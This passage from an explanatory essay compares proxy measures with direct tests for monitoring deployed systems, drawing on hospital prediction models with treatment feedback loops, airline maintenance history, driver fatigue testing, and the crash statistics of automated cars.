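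In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) tested both approaches on simulated patients. Their hypothetical model predicted who would return to hospital within 30 days, and doctors could arrange a follow-up appointment after five days. The true risks rose suddenly at the 500th patient. Several of the researchers work at the FDA, the US agency that regulates medical devices, but the paper does not represent its views.

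A monitor that ignored the effect of the appointments was the fastest to detect a change that affected all patients, but partly because the recorded precision had dropped before the change, when doctors started to use the model. In other scenarios it was among the slowest.

Randomising treatment sped up detection when the change affected patients with appointments, because it gave more patients appointments. Ordinary records were better when the change affected patients without appointments, because those records contained more such patients.

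The choice of measure mattered more. Among the monitors that allowed for treatment, the most powerful checked whether predictions had become too extreme for any group of patients, rather than tracking average precision. This check needs no weights, and it performed about as well on ordinary records as on randomised ones. On ordinary records, it still assumes the data include everything that affects both the treatment and the outcome. It is also harder to interpret, since an alarm may mean the model was badly calibrated for a small group from the start.

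#### Adding the prevented cases back

Those methods can raise an alarm, but most don't show how accurate the model now is. Ansari and colleagues estimate how many cases the alerts prevented and add them back:

true precision = recorded precision + (prevented cases / flagged patients)

In the example, this is 25% + 40/160 = 50%. For sensitivity, the hospital divides the 20 missed cases by all 100 cases (60 recorded and 40 prevented), which shows that the model missed 20% and caught 80%.

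To calculate the number of prevented cases, the hospital needs to know how much more often doctors have treated patients since the launch and how well the treatment works. Suppose nobody received the treatment before the launch, and a trial showed that it lowers the deterioration rate among such patients by 25 percentage points. Treating 160 patients then prevents 40 cases. Any error in the estimated effect changes the result. If the trial had found an effect of 35 points, for example, the corrected precision would be 60%.

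When treatment rates rose by 16 percentage points in the simulations, recorded sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and recorded precision by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values. The method assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts and makes one prediction per patient. Epic's sepsis model doesn't meet the second assumption because it produces a new score every 15 minutes.

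If the model affects treatment only through its alerts, it does not affect patients without an alert. A hospital can therefore track, without correction, the share of unflagged patients who stay well. In the table, this share is 820 of 840 in both columns. A fall in it would be a real warning, though not necessarily about the model, since unflagged patients may have become sicker.

#### Asking doctors to review records

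Doctors can also read a sample of records and decide whether each alert was right. This works best when the model detects something that is already present. For example, a reviewer can often tell from the notes that a patient had sepsis at the time of the alert, even if antibiotics later cured the infection. Review works less well for predictions about the future, because the reviewer has to guess what would have happened without treatment.

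Reviewers should not see the model's score because it could sway them. At 15 minutes a record, 400 reviews take 100 hours. The hospital can save some of this time by applying an automatic definition to all records and using the reviews only to correct it, as with the automatic graders of chatbot answers.

Some substitute measures are easier to use but less informative. A hospital could track death rates, but these also depend on the season, other changes in care and whether staff respond to the alerts. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests five-day survival as a surrogate for 30-day survival, but treatment can alter the five-day outcome as well.

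### What hospitals check

US hospitals report more testing of their predictive models than they used to. The first widely quoted figures come from a *Health Affairs* study that used a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, according to the University of Minnesota. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias, Healthcare Dive reports. Hospitals with high operating margins and those in a larger system were more likely to run these tests.

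ONC, the US government's health-technology office, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive models in 2024 and that 82% of those hospitals tested them for accuracy. The 82% probably includes hospitals that tested only some of their models, whereas the 61% in the *Health Affairs* study probably covers only those that tested all or most. In ONC's analysis of the 2023 survey, 63% of hospitals using models had tested all or most of them for accuracy, and another 17% had tested some. For bias, 44% had tested all or most, the same share as in the *Health Affairs* study. The share that tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024.

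The 2024 survey was the first to cover evaluation or monitoring after launch. ONC found that 58% of users did this for all or most of their models and 20% for some, while 18% of hospitals didn't know. About half of the hospitals that received the survey responded, and ONC weighted the answers to allow for this. The percentages don't show what the monitoring consisted of, and a hospital that counts its alerts every month could presumably answer yes.

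It may also be unclear who should act on a bad result. In 2024, 74% of hospitals said several bodies were accountable for evaluating their models. Sharing responsibility can bring in more expertise, but it can also lead everyone to expect someone else to check. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), which is based on interviews, is named after this second possibility.

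Outside bodies are unlikely to fill the gap if they wait for reports of harm. Price argues in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed. If a patient suffers an obvious injury, someone may report it to the FDA. But a model's loss of accuracy for one group of patients usually produces no such incident, and the regular reporting rules don't cover it.

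### What regulators ask for

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked companies, hospitals and others how they measure the performance of AI medical devices in use. The questions covered metrics, data sources, the balance between expert review and automated monitoring, and what should trigger a closer evaluation. Comments were due by 1 December 2025.

The FDA states that the document is neither draft nor final guidance, and it sets no requirements, including any to measure accuracy. It lists detecting changes in inputs and outputs as one strategy for managing drift, alongside clinical outcomes and user feedback, but doesn't say whether detecting these changes can replace the other two. The FDA also asks how clinicians' use of a device affects its performance, but does not mention that successful treatment can make an accurate device look inaccurate.

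Once Article 72 of the EU's AI Act applies, suppliers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, will have to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. They must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy. The article doesn't prescribe a metric or testing interval, and it doesn't explicitly require data on true outcomes. A supplier could probably rely on proxies for part of its monitoring, but input statistics alone would be weak evidence that a device is still accurate. Hospitals hold the outcome records, so a supplier that wants to test accuracy directly will need them to share those records.

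## Operating hours and direct tests in transport safety

Long before anyone regulated AI, aviation regulators had to choose between direct tests and cheaper substitutes, such as counting operating hours. In the 1950s they assumed that every aircraft part had a safe number of flying hours, so airlines overhauled parts on a schedule whether or not anything was wrong. Two decades of records showed that scheduled overhauls did not improve the reliability of most parts. Hour limits are better justified for drivers and pilots, who still work under them. Companies that run driverless cars count miles.

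### Which aircraft parts wear out

*Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978) explains what United Airlines had learned from its maintenance records. Nowlan and Heap measure ageing by the conditional probability of failure, the chance that a part of a given age will fail during the next stretch of use. For one type of Boeing 737 engine, 69.2% ran for 1,000 hours after a shop visit without failing, and 63.9% ran for 1,200 hours. An engine that had reached 1,000 hours therefore had a 5.3/69.2, or 7.7%, chance of failing in the next 200. This probability rises with age if a part wears out.

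Only 6% of the kinds of item that United analysed had a clear wear-out age. Most of these (4% of the total) followed a bathtub curve, in which the failure rate is high just after installation, stays low for a long time and then rises steeply. The other 2% had the steep rise but no early peak. A further 5% became gradually more likely to fail with age, but the rise never steepened.

The remaining 89% of items eventually failed at a roughly constant rate. Some rarely failed when new but quickly reached that rate, and some failed at that rate from the first hour. Others, particularly electronic equipment, failed most often when new.

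These are percentages of item types, not of failures, and they come from one airline's fleet. The items that wear out include tyres, brake pads and the aircraft's structure, so the 6% figure understates how much wear matters for safety.

A complex item usually has no wear-out age because its parts fail in many different ways, each at a different average age. Overhauling the whole item at a fixed age comes too late for some of these failures and too early for others. It can also raise the failure rate, because a freshly overhauled item returns to the early period when failures are common.

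Even when the risk of failure rises with age, an overhaul limit can cost more than it saves. Without a limit, the 737 engine failed about 552 times per million hours. A limit of 2,000 hours would have reduced this to 416, but the airline would also have sent 302 working engines to the shop, raising total shop visits from 552 to 718. Leaving aside delays and other costs of a failure in service, the limit would have saved money only if a scheduled overhaul cost less than 45% of the price of a repair.

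### How airlines gave up fixed overhauls

The first maintenance programme for the Douglas DC-8, in 1959, scheduled overhauls for 339 items. Airlines could extend the intervals only in small steps, after inspectors had taken apart some items that had reached the current limit and judged whether they could have stayed in service longer.

That year, the inspectors' judgement conflicted with the failure records for two piston engines. Few of the Wright R-3350 engines reached their limit, but those that did looked good, so the inspectors recommended a longer interval. Many Pratt & Whitney R-2800 engines reached theirs, but their parts looked poor, so the inspectors advised against an extension. United's analysts argued that the failure rate of either engine was unlikely to change abruptly just past the current limit. The airline extended both limits and, although the inspectors objected at every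 step, eventually let the R-2800 run for 3,300 hours, with large savings.

The inspectors were experienced and could see inside the engines, but nobody had established which signs of wear came before a failure. A part's appearance is itself a proxy until someone has compared it with later failures.

In 1960 the US aviation regulator, the FAA, tried to tie overhaul limits to measured performance. If crews shut down fewer than 0.10 engines in flight per 1,000 engine hours over three months, the airline could extend its limit by 200 hours. If the rate was above 0.20, it had to cut the limit by 100 hours. The programme didn't last long. Airlines objected strongly, partly because chance had too much influence on the rate. For example, if a fleet logged 10,000 engine hours in three months and its true rate was 0.15, the airline should expect 1.5 shutdowns. But it would have a 22% chance of having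 none, which would earn it the extension, and a 19% chance of having three or more, which would trigger the cut.

A joint committee of the FAA and the airlines concluded in 1961 that reliability and overhaul times were "not necessarily directly associated topics". United then let some complex components, such as cabin compressors, run without an overhaul limit, and their reliability did not fall. The first maintenance programmes for the Boeing 747 and the Douglas DC-10 scheduled only eight items for removal on the 747 and seven on the DC-10.

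### Inspecting condition instead

For many parts, airlines replaced the overhaul with an on-condition inspection, in which a mechanic checks a part at regular intervals and leaves it in place unless it shows a defined sign of approaching failure. Nowlan and Heap set three requirements for such an inspection:

- A mechanic can detect that the part has become less resistant to a specific kind of failure.
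- The airline can define a limit beyond which the part has to come out, and a task that checks for it.
- The time between the warning sign and the failure is reasonably consistent.

One example is a set of 24 bolts that hold an air seal inside a turbine. Broken bolts stay trapped in the seal, so a mechanic turns the engine's fan slowly by hand and listens for a rattle. The engine can stay in service with three or fewer broken bolts, but if there are four or more, someone has to examine the inside of the engine within 75 flying hours.

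The third requirement determines how often to inspect. If a crack takes 600 hours to grow from visible to dangerous, inspections every 1,000 hours can miss it, while inspections every 300 hours give mechanics two chances to find it.

Some faults have no effect that a crew would notice. A broken fire-warning system, for example, looks the same as a working one until there is a fire, so crews test it before every flight. For less critical equipment, the airline has to choose an interval. If a hidden device fails once in 2,000 hours on average and mechanics test it every 500, the device has a 78% chance of still working at the end of the interval and is available about 88% of the time.

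Age limits remained in use where three conditions hold. The risk of failure must rise sharply at an identifiable age, most units must survive to that age, and overhaul or replacement must restore the original resistance to failure. Turbine disks are the clearest case. Each flight stresses the metal, which can eventually break without usable warning. Manufacturers run disks to failure in tests and divide the average life by a large safety factor, sometimes three or four. Airlines discard every disk at the resulting age.

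Airlines can't set such a limit from their own failure records, because a single broken disk could bring down an aircraft. The limit works because use itself causes the damage and the manufacturer has measured how fast it builds up.

### Limits on working hours

People partly meet the same conditions. Being awake for a long time makes them less alert, and sleep restores them. Most countries therefore limit the hours that professional drivers and pilots may work. US truck drivers, for example, may drive for at most 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty.

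The main advantage of an hour limit is that it is easy to apply. A device in the truck can record driving time, an inspector can read the record at the roadside, and neither the driver nor the employer can argue that the driver felt fine. The limit also takes effect before the driver becomes dangerous, whereas a test can find impairment only once it exists. Finally, it protects drivers from employers, who can't demand a fourteenth hour on the grounds that a driver still passes a test.

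But hours on duty are only one cause of fatigue. *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance* cites evidence that long wakefulness does more harm when a person has slept too little on previous nights. The time of day matters too. Under the same hours limit, a driver who slept for four hours and starts at midnight may be unsafe in the first hour, while one who slept well and started at eight in the morning may still be alert in the twelfth.

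#### A ten-minute test of alertness

The psychomotor vigilance test (PVT) measures alertness directly. A person watches a screen for ten minutes and presses a button as soon as each signal appears. The signals come at random intervals of two to ten seconds. Researchers count lapses, which *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance* defines as reaction times above 500 milliseconds. The task is deliberately dull and takes almost no skill, so people hardly improve with practice and researchers can repeat it many times.

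Lapses in attention increase when people sleep too little for many nights. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* compared a group that got five hours a night with one that got six and a half. In the first week, lapses rose at about the same rate in both groups. In the second week, the rate of increase hardly changed for the six-and-a-half-hour group but rose to 2.7 times its first-week level for the five-hour group. A rule based only on the first week would therefore have underestimated the harm of sleeping five hours a night for two weeks.

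People are poor at noticing this decline in themselves. The best-known evidence comes from a 2003 experiment in which Van Dongen and colleagues restricted volunteers to four or six hours in bed for 14 days (described in *Changes in sleep architecture during recurrent cycles of sleep restriction*). The volunteers' performance on the vigilance test kept getting worse while their own ratings of sleepiness levelled off, so anyone relying on those ratings would have concluded that they had adapted.

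Other experiments found a similar pattern in the ratings. In *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*, young men rated their sleepiness on a nine-point scale. Their average rating was 3.2 when they were rested, 3.8 after one short night and 4.7 after four, and it was still 4.7 after seven. The increase was significant in the morning but not in the evening.

Sleepiness ratings do not always level off. *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness*, which reviews several such experiments, mentions one in which ratings did not rise after the first six-hour night but then increased strongly. Self-ratings therefore have some value, but a driver who reports being "no more tired than yesterday" may still have become less safe.

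#### Why companies don't simply test everyone

A vigilance test can stop a tired driver who is still within the hour limit, and it lets an alert driver continue. But it takes ten minutes of every shift, and a tired person may concentrate for that long and then fall asleep on the motorway. A good result at six in the morning is also weak evidence of alertness at four in the afternoon. The test measures reactions to a signal on a screen, so it is still a proxy for safe driving, though a closer one than hours.

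A company would also need to set a pass mark, which is hard because people's normal reaction times differ. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drivers are dangerously tired, and a test catches 80% of them but also fails 10% of the others. It would stop 135 drivers, including 95 who were fit to drive. Drivers who lose a day's pay to a false alarm will dispute the result, and some will look for ways to cheat.

Fatigue risk management avoids some of these problems by using tests to check schedules instead of individuals. US aviation rules let an airline exceed the standard limits if the FAA approves a system that keeps flights at least as safe. An airline that wants to fly a longer route could track the sleep of some of its crews, give them vigilance tests during the flights and compare their lapses with those of crews on a permitted route. If the results are good, the airline gets a new limit that, like the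 standard ones, is easy to enforce. The crews also have less reason to cheat, since a bad score doesn't ground anyone. The new limit holds only for similar schedules, so the airline has to keep checking as routes and start times change.

### Miles and takeovers in automated driving

Kalra and Paddock (2016) write in *Driving to Safety* that automated cars are "never drunk, distracted, or tired". The software does not tire from driving, just as a language model's fixed weights do not tire from use, so limiting its driving hours would be pointless, although tyres and sensors still wear out. Companies instead cite the number of miles driven as a sign of safety.

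Total mileage is useful as the denominator of a crash rate, but on its own it shows only how many chances the cars have had to crash. A million miles on quiet, dry streets are weaker evidence of safety than a million in heavy traffic and rain, and a fleet with a poor safety record accumulates miles as fast as one with a good record.

Test cars usually carry a trained driver who takes control when a failure seems imminent, and the developer can later work out what the car would have done. The number of these takeovers seems more closely related to safety, but it also depends on how cautious the driver is. A company could halve it by telling drivers to wait longer. Each takeover also prevents anyone from observing whether it was necessary, just as successful treatment hides whether a hospital's alert was right.

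The count stops once the driver leaves the car, though remote staff may still step in. Companies report these remote staff differently. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that in federal crash reports for driverless cars, Waymo enters "none" as the operator, while its former competitor Cruise entered a remote operator. A search for crashes with no operator between 2021 and 2024 therefore returned 455 from Waymo and only one from any other company.

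#### How many miles a safety claim needs

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive before their record could support a claim about safety. Let R be the probability of driving one mile without a failure, and C the required confidence. If no failures occur at all, the distance needed is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

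That is the most favourable case, because even a very safe fleet will eventually be in a fatal crash. The table shows that the distance is longer for more realistic claims and shorter for more common events.

| Claim about the automated cars | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
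| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than people (80% chance of showing it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The human baseline also changes over time. US traffic deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars became safer, so an automated fleet that was safer than the average human driver in 1994 might not have been in 2013. Police records miss many minor crashes, so a company that records all of its own will look worse than it should compared with human drivers.

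### What the crash records show

Waymo's fleet has since grown far beyond 100 cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites company figures of 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. At the 2013 death rate, human drivers would have caused about two deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would not have supported the fatality claim at that point.

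The evidence is much stronger for crashes in general. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), funded by US insurers, compared Waymo with human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent* (2026). With 64 crashes, the margin of error on Waymo's rate is about 25% either way, so chance can't explain a 68% gap. Detecting a difference this large takes only a few million miles, compared with 65 million for the 20% difference in the table.

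IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Collision Repair Mag reports that the Austin figure is based on only about 555,000 miles. At the average human rate across the four cities, human drivers would have had about two crashes in that distance, so one crash more or less would have changed the Austin result greatly.

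The comparison left out motorways, where Waymo did not operate during the study period, and covered only one company because no other published enough mileage. Staff also had to read descriptions of crashes to decide which ones the police would have recorded. According to the study, this method is unsustainable as fleets grow.

#### Crashes without a mileage figure

Jang used the federal reports of all companies to study which kinds of crash automated cars have, which doesn't require mileage data. A language model sorted the crash descriptions into the categories that the government uses for human drivers' crashes. Crashes with no other vehicle made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers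 in the same records, the ratio was one to one.

This method shows how misleading some common measures of severity are. It can't show whether a company's cars crash more often than human drivers do, because if every kind of crash doubled, each kind's share would stay the same.

Tow counts can overstate the damage to automated cars, because companies also tow cars that can't resume driving by themselves, even if the damage is slight. In 791 of the crashes, only the automated car needed a tow, while in 159 the other vehicle did.

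Injuries are harder to compare because many driverless cars are empty. In Jang's comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of crashes with human drivers. But 52% of the driverless cars had no passengers. In crashes where the driverless car had passengers, someone was hurt 44% of the time, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Part of the 81% reduction in injury crashes that IIHS reports for Waymo may therefore come from fewer people on board rather than better driving.

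### After a software update

A crash record describes the software that was running at the time. After an update, the earlier miles are evidence of the new version's safety only if the update did not change how the car behaves in situations that lead to crashes. Those miles probably still apply after a correction to the map of one street, but they may not after the installation of a new model for predicting what pedestrians will do. Nobody can tell from the mileage which kind of update was made.

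Kalra and Paddock warn that confirming a change in performance would itself take many millions of miles. Their formula gives an idea of the scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from an old crash rate to a new one, a company needs about

n = new rate × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (new rate − old rate)]²

If an update raised Waymo's crash rate by a quarter, from 1.28 to 1.6 crashes per million miles, detecting the change would take about 97 million miles, nearly twice the distance in the IIHS study. Waymo's figures for the winter of 2025–26 imply that its fleet drives roughly 15 to 30 million miles a month, so this would take three to seven months. The company may well have released another update by then. If the rate doubled, detecting the change would take about 10 million miles, which the fleet could drive in ten to twenty days.

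Both figures assume that the company knows the old rate exactly and that traffic has not changed. A fairer comparison would keep the old version on half of the cars and run both versions in the same cities during the same weeks. Detecting a doubling of the rate would then take about 15 million miles with each version, and the company would learn of it before the update reached the whole fleet.

Kalra and Paddock also recommend simulations and tests of specific scenarios, which let a developer run both versions through the same difficult situations without risk to anyone. These tests can catch a serious fault before release, but they cover only the situations someone thought to include, and a simulated cyclist may not react as a real one would. Regulators would still need crash records from the road to check whether versions that do well in simulation have fewer crashes.
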